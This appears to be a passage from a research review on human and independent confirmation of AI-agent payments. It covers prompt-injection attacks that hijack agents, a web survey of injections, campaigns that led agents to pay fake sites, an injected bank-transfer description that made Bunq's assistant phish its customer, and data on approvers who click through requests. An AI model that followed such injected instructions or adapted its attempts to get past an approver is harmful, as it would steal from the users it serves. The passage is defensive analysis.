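The results cover 293 trials on five models. Without confirmation, attack success ranged from 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 100% for Qwen3.6-27B. The abstract gives this range, but the introduction says 80% to 100%, which omits the Gemini result. The upper end is weak evidence, because Qwen3.6-27B had only seven trials across all four conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b account for 248 of the 293 trials. In a separate, small run with GPT-4.1, 80% of attacks succeeded without confirmation and none succeeded with the card.

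The fall to 0% is less impressive than it looks because the simulated approver follows different rules for the two kinds of confirmation, although Irshad and colleagues describe it as identical in both. With the ordinary confirmation, it refuses only if the text contains one of five words, such as "transfer" or "pay", that the user did not mention. With the independent card, it refuses every action that the software marks as high-risk. The result therefore shows that the software flagged every attack that reached it, but a real person might see the same warning and approve anyway.

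The software also never caused the approver to refuse a legitimate task, but the choice of tasks made such refusals unlikely. On the ordinary pages, the tasks either sent nothing to an outsider or used a recipient and amount that the user had supplied. If the test had included invoices, the rate of false refusals might have been far above zero, because the simulated approver would also have obeyed the card's warnings about real suppliers' accounts.

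The study's strongest evidence is about the confirmation that copied the page's label. Attacks succeeded 72% of the time with it and 78% of the time without any confirmation. On the page with the disguised transfer, every attack succeeded, because someone who reads "Save draft" has no reason to object. This result doesn't depend much on how the person is simulated.

### Test cases from outside

Designers tend to write test attacks that their own system can handle. Weng openly reports an example from a prototype that describes the commands an agent gives a computer. An earlier version let no attack in Weng's own test set through without a warning, but it missed common abuses of trusted programs. The current version also caught all 22 attacks in its own test set, but on the published collection of 1,330 abuses it let the 10.0% mentioned earlier through without a warning.

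Of those 133 misses, 85 involved writing files to temporary folders that the prototype did not classify as important. Another 21 were clearer failures, in which the prototype did not detect a dangerous function in a seemingly harmless program. The miss rate was 15.0% before Weng broadened the checks on writing files and reading passwords, among other changes. It could presumably fall again with a further update or rise with a new collection of attacks.

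The prototype would also have asked for approval of 95.9% of the 28,798 normal commands, including the 87.0% that it marked as impossible to inspect. Few people would read such requests carefully for long. These percentages should not be applied to payments, which are much easier to describe.

### How hard the attackers tried

None of these experiments is fully adaptive by the standard of Nasr and colleagues, whose attackers knew the defence and revised their attempts. The script in the main study uses one technique per scenario and does not change after a refusal. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who tried every technique against each design would do better, especially against agent-written cards, and might find untested attacks on the independent card.

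Suppose an attacker faces the skimming approver and can choose whichever scripted technique works best. In the experiments, lying about the recipient works every time when the agent writes the card. An independent card reduces that to 10%, but flooding the approver with requests still works about half the time. For this attacker, the success rates are therefore closer to 100% with the agent-written card and 50% with the independent card than to the headline figures of 54% and 3%. Neither design stops actions for which the policy doesn't require approval.

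The main study is stricter than most in assuming that the attacker already controls the agent, so better injection text would make no difference. Tests that include the injection step can be misleading when the attack text is fixed. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro with an injection detector, AgentDojo's fixed attacks never succeeded, but *AutoDojo* found attacks that worked 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% on banking tasks.

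In the replay by Kodathala and colleagues, the agent's actions after the hijacking are fixed. A capable attacker would adapt those too, perhaps by choosing an action that looks as close as possible to what the user wanted, or by spreading the harm over several steps that each look acceptable. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor against such multi-step harm by letting it block actions automatically. For one agent, the share of unsafe actions that went through fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

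Irshad and colleagues test two attacks that they call adaptive, both aimed specifically at their design. In one, the page changes the payee after approval, and in the other, the attacker's email address contains a name from the user's request. The card stopped both, but the researchers had built a countermeasure for each. They leave a systematic test with changing web pages to future work. Yang and colleagues had no adaptive attackers, and every forbidden action in their results came from an honest request.

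Some model approvers explain their refusals, which helps honest agents but could also help attackers. When its automatic reviewer rejects an action by Codex, OpenAI tells Codex why, and in more than half of such cases in internal use, Codex then finds an acceptable way to continue. A hijacked agent could use the same explanation to improve its next attempt. To limit this risk, OpenAI stops the run after repeated refusals. The company tests safety on artificially altered data because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions.

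A payment gateway could avoid giving such help by telling the agent only that the approver refused.

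## Studies of people who approve what agents do

In the simulations, the researchers set the skimming approver to miss a changed recipient one time in five. Experiments with people suggest that this rate was too low. Participants accepted between about a quarter and nearly nine tenths of the requests they should have refused, depending on the display and the setting.

### Small actions nobody asked for

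In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an agent through one simulated day of email, travel and errands. The participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying travel insurance for $12 or reading the user's recent bank transactions.

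Each participant used one of three permission systems. The first group allowed or denied each action. In the second group, a language model let eight actions run automatically and sent the participant the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. The third group wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five actions fitted none of these categories and ran automatically.

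| Permission system | People | Average requests per person | Unrequested actions approved when the system asked | Unrequested actions that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 34 | 18 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 40.3% |
| A model reviews actions first | 44 | 10 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 46.1% |
| The person writes rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (66.8%) | 60.4% |

One harmless action, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, raises all of these rates. In the first group, 30 of the 34 people approved the call. Without it, the group's approval rate falls to 32%. Approval of the other six actions ranged from 21% for a public post that the user was travelling to 35% for four of these actions, including the insurance and the bank transactions.

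After statistical adjustment, the group with rules written in advance blocked 20 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than the people who approved everything (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). This is surprising, because people might be expected to decide more carefully before the agent starts than in the middle of a task. The 14.5-point gap between the group with advance rules and the group with model review is less certain, because it was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

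The rules helped so little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Most unrequested actions therefore came back to them as requests, and they approved two thirds of those. Only 15 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran were permitted by an "allow" rule. Every action that read private information went beyond the tasks, so "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the tasks, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for that category. They could not have known this in advance, and it was reasonable to want to see each case first, but they then approved most of the cases they saw.

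It is unclear why this group approved more. The most cautious people had chosen "never" and so received no requests, which raises the 66.8%. But that cannot explain the 60.4%, because it counts every automatic block in the group's favour. Yan also added people to this group later without random assignment, but the first 94 participants show the same pattern. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already done the checking. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

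What people said beforehand poorly predicted what they approved. In 56 cases, a participant in the third group was asked to approve an action that they had said, before the simulated day, the agent should never take. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

No attacker took part in this study, but someone whose agent has been hijacked faces much the same task of noticing that an action was not part of the request. Conditions were fairly favourable, because participants saw accurate descriptions in plain language, with the recipient, amount or data involved, and nothing on the screen recommended approval. An independent card would provide similar information.

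However, the participants were not risking their own money or data. Some may also have thought the insurance was a good idea, and accepting a useful extra is different from failing to notice a theft. The 36-month renewal in the invoice example is more like such extras, since a manager might see a longer term as a sensible variation on the request. The wrong account number is a different problem, because the manager did ask for a payment and the number does not look excessive or out of place.

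### When the agent works for an attacker

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave people compromised agents. They recruited 303 participants online, most of them frequent AI users with a university degree. Each person completed three of nine tasks without knowing that the study was about attacks. In one task, the agent recommended a job candidate because of a note hidden in a CV. In another, a travel agent favoured one company and inflated a competitor's price. In a third, a mail agent sent private information to an outsider and then deleted the evidence.

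After the tasks, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual. "Yes" and "unsure" both counted as noticing.

| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every answer | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious | 25.0% |

With only the notice at the start, 2.7% correctly identified the attack. Even with an alert that stopped their work, three quarters noticed nothing.

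The differences between the warnings are less certain than the low rates overall. The paper's text gives group sizes of 101, 103 and 99 people, but its tables give 183, 60 and 60. Another table lists 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack, so the lower percentages may be rates per task. Li and colleagues also report that technical experts noticed attacks less often than other users, but the gap was a few percentage points and may be due to chance.

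The interrupting alert seems to have helped more when people could easily check the agent's work. When the agent wrote a cover letter, the share who noticed something rose from 6.3% with the initial notice to 40% with the alert. For answers to a web search, it rose from 9.8% to 50%. For the travel prices and the mailbox, it reached only 15%. An account number is also hard to check, because the manager has to compare it with a reliable record.

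The reminders and alerts also often increased trust in the agent among participants who saw them but missed the attack. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was protecting them. An approval card could have the same effect if people treat it as evidence that somebody has checked the payment.

These participants did not approve individual actions, and none of them had an independent confirmation card. The study therefore shows how rarely people suspect an agent when they have to judge it by its own output, but it does not measure how they would respond to an accurate description of a theft.

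### Attention follows the agent

A person approving an agent's choice may not see what the agent passed over. Tang, Chen and colleagues (*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 2025) studied this with web pages designed to manipulate visitors, for example through preselected options or terms hidden in small print. Each of 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and eight while watching a recording of OpenAI's Operator. They could let the recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

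People avoided the manipulation more often when supervising an agent than when working alone in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. These counts come from the paper's table, although its text reports an improvement in 14 tasks. The largest gain was for preselected settings, which 33% of people avoided alone and 80% avoided while supervising. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people, so the results for single tasks are rough.

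People often escaped the manipulation without recognising it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several said they had looked only at the product the agent selected. Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made its choices.

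When the agent asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order, participants almost always examined the action and then confirmed it. A confirmation request can therefore get people to look at an action without giving them a reason to refuse it. For example, if the supplier's website offers a 12-month renewal as well as the 36-month one the agent chose, a card generated from the tool call would show the manager the 36-month term but not the shorter option.

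### Confident and wrong

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people check finished work. They gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python six programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it contained an error that the checks missed. The instructions explained that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

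Participants fixed 28 of the 71 errors that the checks had missed (39%). In 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. People who knew more Python did better, but experience with agents made no measurable difference. Those who found the error spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8.

A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task just before had a visible error, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers allowed for that difference. If the pattern holds for payments, a manager who refuses a suspicious request in the morning may be no more careful than usual that afternoon.

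Checking code takes longer and is more technical than approving a payment, and the experimenters, not an attacker, introduced these errors. The relevant result is how much confidence people took from a check that tested something else. A card that labels a payment "verified" could mislead a manager in the same way if the gateway has verified only the binding.

### Approval as a habit

People clicked through requests long before they had agents. Hossain and colleagues summarise the older research, which found that few people read or understood the permission screens that phones displayed when they installed an app, and that people accepted consent dialogs out of habit if these looked like familiar boilerplate. It also found that how well security warnings worked depended strongly on their design.

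Data from AI companies suggest that the habit has carried over. Anthropic reported in an earlier article on Claude Code that users accept 93% of permission requests, and by August 2026 it was reporting 97%. These figures alone prove little, because most of the requests are for routine commands that users should accept, and a careful person might also approve 97% of them.

In a controlled test, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task. At some point in each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

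Anthropic had an interest in the comparison. It was testing human approval against its own classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and it used the result to justify making the classifier the default. The testers were also working on somebody else's code in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, and a computer command is harder to read than a card with a payee and an amount. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is so low that managers who approve payments would have to do several times better before anyone could rely on them.

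The test also resembles real work in one respect that the other experiments do not, because the dangerous request was rare.

| Study | Requests that people should have refused | Share of these approved |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, four displays | 6 of 12 | 24% to 55% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 40% |
| Yan, review by a model first | 7 of 10 | 46% |
| Anthropic, coding commands | 1 in a session | 86% |

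The tasks differ too much to attribute the last figure to rarity alone. Yan's group that should have refused seven out of 10 requests was no stricter than the group that should have refused seven out of 18, which suggests that a high share of bad requests does not make people suspicious. But Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main risk once violations are rare, and a manager may approve honest invoices for months before a false one arrives.

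According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have switched off its permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for computer commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. About half of those who use it through a command line have written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of these rules are broad enough to permit almost anything. Similarly, OpenAI found that a sizable minority in its internal traffic allowed every command that begins with "python". OpenAI attributes careless approvals to lack of expertise, fatigue, or both.

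Experience seems to make people more permissive. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users do so more often. That may be sensible if the agent has done well on harmless work, but this record is no evidence of how the agent will behave when an attacker's text reaches it.

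Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses each mode and for what. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

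### Changes that might help

Designers have proposed several ways to get better decisions from the same people. Only some of them appear in these experiments.

| Change | Tested on people in these studies? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer requests | Yes | No fewer bad approvals |
| Exact details and context | Yes | Fewer bad approvals, slower decisions |
| A plain statement of the consequence | Yes | Probably a small further gain |
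| An alert that interrupts | Yes, but not on approval requests | More people noticed a problem, though most still did not |
| Retyping a detail | No | Unknown |
| A delay | No | Unknown |

The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test is a good reason to ask people for approval less often. However, when Yan's model review cut the number of requests from 18 to 10, people spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8 and still approved as many unrequested actions. Fewer requests do not seem to make people better at judging those that remain. They may prevent fatigue over a long day, but that would be hard to detect in a session of about 11 minutes.

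What users are asked to approve may matter more. Claude Code's users reject 39% of Claude's plans, but only 3% of requests for single actions. Some of this difference must come from users who want the work done another way, rather than from users who have spotted a danger. But it at least shows that the same users can engage with a question when it seems worth answering.

The study by Hossain and colleagues gives the best evidence on wording, because the display with the full log and the one with a statement of the consequence contained the same facts. In the auditor example, reviewers who saw the statement read that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that sending it would transfer those rows. They had to compare this with the original instruction themselves.

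After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the statement than with the log. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the true effect could be zero. With the statement, people also answered more questions about the action correctly (82% against 77%) and took less time (a median of 33 seconds against 39). The shortest display took 16 seconds, and people found it much less demanding. An approver who handles 40 payments a day would need about 11 more minutes with the statement than with the shortest display. That seems a small amount of time for a firm, but it may be enough to make a busy manager skim.

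Even with the best display, people made errors that are hard to explain by a lack of information. In some scenarios the violation was visible in the call itself, for example when the user had prohibited the recipient. People who saw the statement of the consequence still approved seven of 40 such requests. When a violation depended on several earlier steps, they approved seven of 30 requests, the same number as people who saw the log.

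With retyping, the approver would have to enter part of the account number or the amount before the button works. Researchers who study reliance on AI advice call such devices cognitive forcing functions, because they make people engage with a problem before accepting an answer. Whether retyping would help with an invoice probably depends on where the approver gets the number. A manager who copies the account number from the card hasn't checked that it is correct. If they had to enter it from last year's invoice or the firm's payment records, a mismatch would stop the payment.

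For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown after which the agent proceeds unless the user cancels. This saves effort but treats silence as consent, so it would be a poor choice for payments. Another kind of delay keeps the "approve" button inactive for a few seconds. People who found the hidden programming errors took nearly twice as long as those who missed them, but this does not show that making everyone wait would help. They may have taken longer because they had already noticed something, and a manager can spend a forced wait looking at another screen.

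Yan also proposes that software learn narrower rules from repeated decisions. If a manager keeps approving payments to one supplier, the system could offer to allow that supplier in future and continue to ask about new ones. This would replace "ask" with a decision where the manager has enough experience to make one. Nobody in the experiment used such rules. For payments, the permission should specify the supplier's account as well as its name.

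### Attackers who adapt to the person

No published study appears to have tested an independent card on people facing an attacker who adapts. Kodathala and colleagues simulated their approvers and call a user study "the natural next step". Hossain and colleagues showed people the exact details of each call, but used a fixed set of scenarios. Li and colleagues also used fixed attacks. They did not test attacks that adapt to when a particular user trusts the agent, which they leave for future work.

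An adaptive attacker would probably do better than these experiments suggest, because people's answers depend so much on what the action looks like. Yan's participants were far more willing to accept a phone call than a public post. An attacker who could observe a particular person's approvals and refusals would soon learn which requests that person approves.

Repeated requests would make an approval more likely. In Yan's first group, several of the unrequested actions had about a 35% chance of approval. If a gateway locked the agent out after three such requests and the answers were independent, the agent would have about a 73% chance of getting at least one approval.

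The answers would not be fully independent, because some people refuse nearly everything. People would probably also refuse a payment of 4,200 euros to an unknown account more often than travel insurance for $12, but nobody has measured how much more often.

A useful experiment would have people approve payments for several weeks, with real records to consult and very few attacks among many honest invoices. Attackers could adapt after each refusal. One group would see cards written by the agent, and another would see cards produced independently of it. The experiment would also have to count how often people refuse a genuine supplier that has changed banks.

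## What incidents and older payment systems show

Real incidents partly make up for the lack of such an experiment, because attackers choose their own methods and victims lose money. But much of the public evidence about agents so far consists of attempts and demonstrations. Bank payments and cryptocurrency provide a longer record of how well confirmation works, because people were approving transactions on separate devices well before agents could prepare them.

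### Injections on the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of an October 2025 snapshot of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of two other databases brought the total to 15,387.

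The researchers sorted these by apparent aim, and some injections had more than one:

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Prevent the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is a bot | 3,096 |
| Override the system's instructions, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, a source or a person | 1,521 |
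| Obtain secrets or the system's own instructions | 13 |

None of the categories concerns payments. Site operators had put 78% of the injections on their own pages, often to deter software that copies their content. An agent that came across one of these by chance would probably find an instruction to write nonsense, which is annoying but does the user little harm.

This is only mildly reassuring for the office manager, because the attack in the invoice example would arrive by email and the survey covered only public web pages. Khodayari and colleagues also describe their count as a lower bound. A phrase search misses unusual wording, most other languages and text inside images, and a site can show an injection only to visitors that look like AI agents. They cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025 but did not estimate how common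 they were to begin with.

The researchers also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, giving each model the page in four formats and asking for a summary. The models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed commercial ones. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. Another 13% of runs produced errors, mainly because the page was too long for the model, so the low success rate is not entirely due to models resisting the injections.

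These tests have the same weakness as other fixed sets of attacks, because nobody had adapted the texts to the models. They also covered only the summaries. A model might write an odd summary but still refuse to make a payment, or summarise correctly and later act on something it read.

### Websites that tried to make agents pay

Some injections are aimed at money. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described two such campaigns in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One used a fake software documentation page with hidden instructions for agents to buy a developer licence for about $3, by card or in cryptocurrency. Zscaler linked the page to ten code repositories, each of which led to a similar site. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and tried to make AI systems recommend the fake site as the real one.

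Zscaler built an agent with a browser and a payment tool, and ran it on 26 models in a test environment without real money. Four of them paid for the licence: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent had no spending limit and nobody had to approve its payments, so the result shows what can happen without those safeguards.

Zscaler found no one who had lost money. The wallet named on the site had received payments, but all were larger than the amount the site demanded, and Zscaler suspects that its owner had used it in earlier frauds. Losses remain possible because the wallet's history would not reveal card payments. However, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), lists financial losses as a result of the campaigns. A count of losses based on such entries would include an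 attempt with no confirmed loss.

The small price may be deliberate. In SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, suggested that payments of $1 to $5 avoid fraud alerts and stay within the spending limits that users typically give agents. Banker recommends human approval for every financial transaction. Requiring approval only for new payees, whatever the amount, would be less demanding and would also have caught the $3 licence fee, which a rule covering only large payments would have missed.

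However, a developer might well approve the fee. An independent card would accurately show $3 going to an unfamiliar company, and software licences are a normal expense. Yan's participants often accepted similar small extras, such as travel insurance. The site also showed human visitors the same demand, so a developer who opened the page to check the agent's work would have found a plausible reason to pay.

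The imitation of DeBank was less successful. When Zscaler gave the 26 models the real DeBank site for comparison, none accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it also saw other websites, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it saw nothing else. An approver who can compare an invoice's account number with the firm's own records has a similar advantage over one who sees only the invoice.

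### A two-cent transfer to a Bunq customer

An attacker can also deliver an injection through a payment. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test that their company, Blue41, ran for Bunq, an online bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent 0.02 euros to an account and put an injection in the transfer description. When the account holder asked the bank's assistant a routine question about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and produced a phishing message asking the account holder to log in again.

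The message appeared in the bank's own app and could mention the customer's real transactions, which would make it far more convincing than a phishing email. Sending transfers to 1,000 customers would cost the attacker only 20 euros plus any fees, but would require their account numbers.

Bunq already had safeguards, but they did not stop the injection, which resembled ordinary transaction data. Blue41 and the bank discussed several remedies, including giving the assistant fewer fields written by outsiders and restricting the links it could show. They then confirmed that Bunq's changes had fixed the problem.

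Vissers and Van hamme demonstrated the method but do not report that criminals used it on Bunq's customers. They give no success rate, and their company sells protection against such attacks. The case is still good evidence that a few words from a stranger could take over a real bank's assistant despite its existing defences.

A confirmation step for payments would not have stopped the message. The assistant did not try to pay anyone, so there was no payment call to hold back or use to generate a confirmation card. It only gave its user false information, which an assistant can do even if it has no power to act.

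Confirmation might help later, if the customer believes the message and enters a password on the attacker's page. When the attacker logs in and starts a transfer, the bank sends the customer a request that shows the payee and the amount. A customer who reads it carefully can refuse. But the bank's own app has just announced a security check, so the customer expects a request and may approve it without much thought.

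The office manager could face the same problem. Before an independent card arrives, a hijacked agent could write in its chat that the supplier has changed banks and that a colleague has already confirmed the new account. The card would correctly mark the payee as new, but the manager would already have a false explanation for it. Kodathala and colleagues' approach can keep the agent's words off the card, but the agent can still write to the manager elsewhere.

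A bank can reduce this risk by limiting what its assistant may display. For example, it could block links in the chat and show login requests only in a part of the app where the assistant cannot write. Customers would also need to know that a login request in the chat is never genuine.

### Strong authentication in European payments

European banks have years of experience with confirming payments, including dynamic linking, which ties an approval to the payee and the amount. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB), covers fraud across the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) from 2022 to 2024. Fraud rose from 3.5 billion euros in 2023 to 4.2 billion in 2024, which was still only about 0.002% of the value of all payments (EBA, 2025).

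The report compares payments with and without strong authentication:

| Type of payment | Fraud as a share of value, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Cards, within the European Economic Area | Twice as high without strong authentication |
| Cards, to recipients outside it | Three times as high without strong authentication |
| Bank transfers | Higher with strong authentication |

The result for bank transfers does not mean that authentication causes fraud. Banks skip authentication mainly where they expect little fraud, for example when customers move money between their own accounts or companies use their own secure payment systems. Fraud in those company systems was around 0.0001% of the value transferred. The transfers that do require authentication are larger or riskier, and so more attractive to criminals.

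The comparison for cards has the same problem, because payments with and without authentication differ in other ways too. But banks exempt card payments they consider low-risk from authentication, which should make the group without it look safer. That group still had more fraud, so authentication probably does reduce card fraud.

Transfers exempted from authentication because the payee was on the customer's trusted list had a higher fraud rate than bank transfers as a whole, even though the customer has to authenticate to add a payee. The EBA and ECB do not explain why. A firm that lets its agent pay known suppliers without asking should not assume that those payments are safe.

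Criminals increasingly persuade customers to make the payment themselves. This method accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2023 and 74%, or roughly 1.85 billion euros, in 2024. In most other cases, the criminal issued the payment order directly. Altering a customer's order accounted for only 1% to 2% of the value.

Binding is designed to stop such alterations. The low figure may mean that dynamic linking works well, or that criminals seldom needed to alter orders because persuasion was easier, and the data cannot show which. Either way, binding alone would not stop most of today's bank transfer fraud.

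The 74% figure also does not measure how often accurate displays fail. The category includes customers who approved without reading and customers who read everything correctly but believed a lie about who would receive the money. A clearer display could help the customers who did not read, but the others need a way to check what they were told. If the manager approved a forged invoice, the firm would be in the same position as a customer who believed a lie.

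The overall fraud rate for bank transfers, about 0.001% of their value, doesn't measure how well people detect fraud either. Nearly all transfers are honest, so the rate would be low even if people approved every fraudulent request they received. Calculating how often people catch fraud would also require the number of attempts customers refused, but the report counts only the fraudulent payments that went through.

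The average fraudulent transfer in 2024 was 2,155 euros, compared with 5,370 euros for all transfers. The size of the manager's 4,200-euro payment would therefore not make it look unusual.

Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers, but only 38% of those from card fraud. Their share was around 59% in Austria and more than 80% in most other countries. The EBA attributes the high share for transfers mainly to scams that trick users into paying. Another possible reason, according to the EBA and ECB, is that some banks treat every payment with strong authentication as authorised by the customer. The high share for transfers fits the legal position of the manager, whose genuine approval would make the money harder to recover.

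National figures are more recent but less detailed. The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026) reports that payment fraud in Ireland grew by more than a quarter in 2025. Austria's central bank, the OeNB (2026), put fraud losses at 45.2 million euros in the first half of 2025, 70 million in the second half and, in preliminary figures, 50.8 million in the first half of 2026. The latest fall coincided with the first full half-year in which euro-area banks had to check that payees' names matched their accounts, but one half-year in one country is too little to show that the checks caused it.

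None of these statistics separates payments prepared by AI agents from those prepared by people. They are most useful as evidence about the approver, who will face many of the same lies whoever prepares the payment.

### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded. The case is a severe test of separate confirmation, although no AI agent was involved, because at least three people had to approve each transaction from the wallet, signing with separate hardware devices.

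The signers believed they were approving a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets. They had prepared it on the website of Safe, which supplied the wallet software. According to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*, the security firm Sygnia found that attackers had taken over a Safe developer's computer and planted software aimed at Bybit's signers. The website then displayed the expected transfer but sent a different transaction to the signers' devices. By approving it, they gave the attackers control of the wallet. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* notes that the FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea.

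The devices received the real transaction but could not show what it meant. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to both this limitation and the altered website. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what the signers may have seen and found only small differences between the genuine and false requests, in data that few people could read. One detail might have raised suspicion, but Bybit had made a legitimate transaction of the same unusual type the month before.

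The signers could also have been more careful. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last to sign, saw the correct address and details on the website. Zhou admitted that he did not check the data on the hardware device before signing.

Bybit had an approval channel on separate devices, and binding worked as intended, because the signatures were valid only for the transaction that ran. But the signers lacked a readable description generated from that transaction by something the attackers could not alter. In the invoice example, this would be like a manager reading "4,200 euros to the supplier" on a compromised laptop and then approving a string of digits on a phone.

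The three signers all relied on the same website, so they were likely to make the same mistake together. Having three of them therefore helped much less than it would have if their mistakes had been independent. If each independently missed a bad transaction 40% of the time, all three would miss it only 6.4% of the time (0.4³). A firm that requires two managers to approve large payments has the same weakness if both read cards from one compromised gateway. The second manager can catch a colleague's careless mistake, but would see the same false card.

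The theft also shows why the proofs by Kodathala and colleagues have to assume that the approval page is accurate. An attacker who altered the gateway's page could mislead the manager much as the website misled Bybit's signers. The attackers got in through a supplier, and a firm that buys a gateway likewise depends on the security of the gateway's developers.

An ordinary firm is probably less likely to face such an attack, because a state-backed group will put far more effort into stealing $1.4 billion than a fraudster will put into one invoice. But a gateway that approves payments for thousands of firms could be worth that effort.

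CertiK describes a similar deception before the Bybit theft, in which attackers stole from Radiant Capital, another cryptocurrency company. They compromised several developers' devices, and the screens again showed legitimate transactions while the hardware wallets received malicious ones. Neither manual screen checks nor transaction simulations exposed the fraud. Two cases are too few to establish how often separate devices fail, and the many attacks that such devices stop seldom make the news.

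A readable device display might have prevented the Bybit theft, but this is uncertain because at least one signer did not look at the device. Rivas and colleagues recommend a simpler wallet that permits only the few kinds of transfer a company needs, because a device can display those in plain language. They also suggest an internal service that checks every transaction against fixed rules. Such a service could have rejected a transaction that changed who controlled the wallet, regardless of what the signers saw on their screens. A payment gateway could likewise reject an agent's request to change the approval rules or register a new approving device, so the manager could not approve it by mistake.
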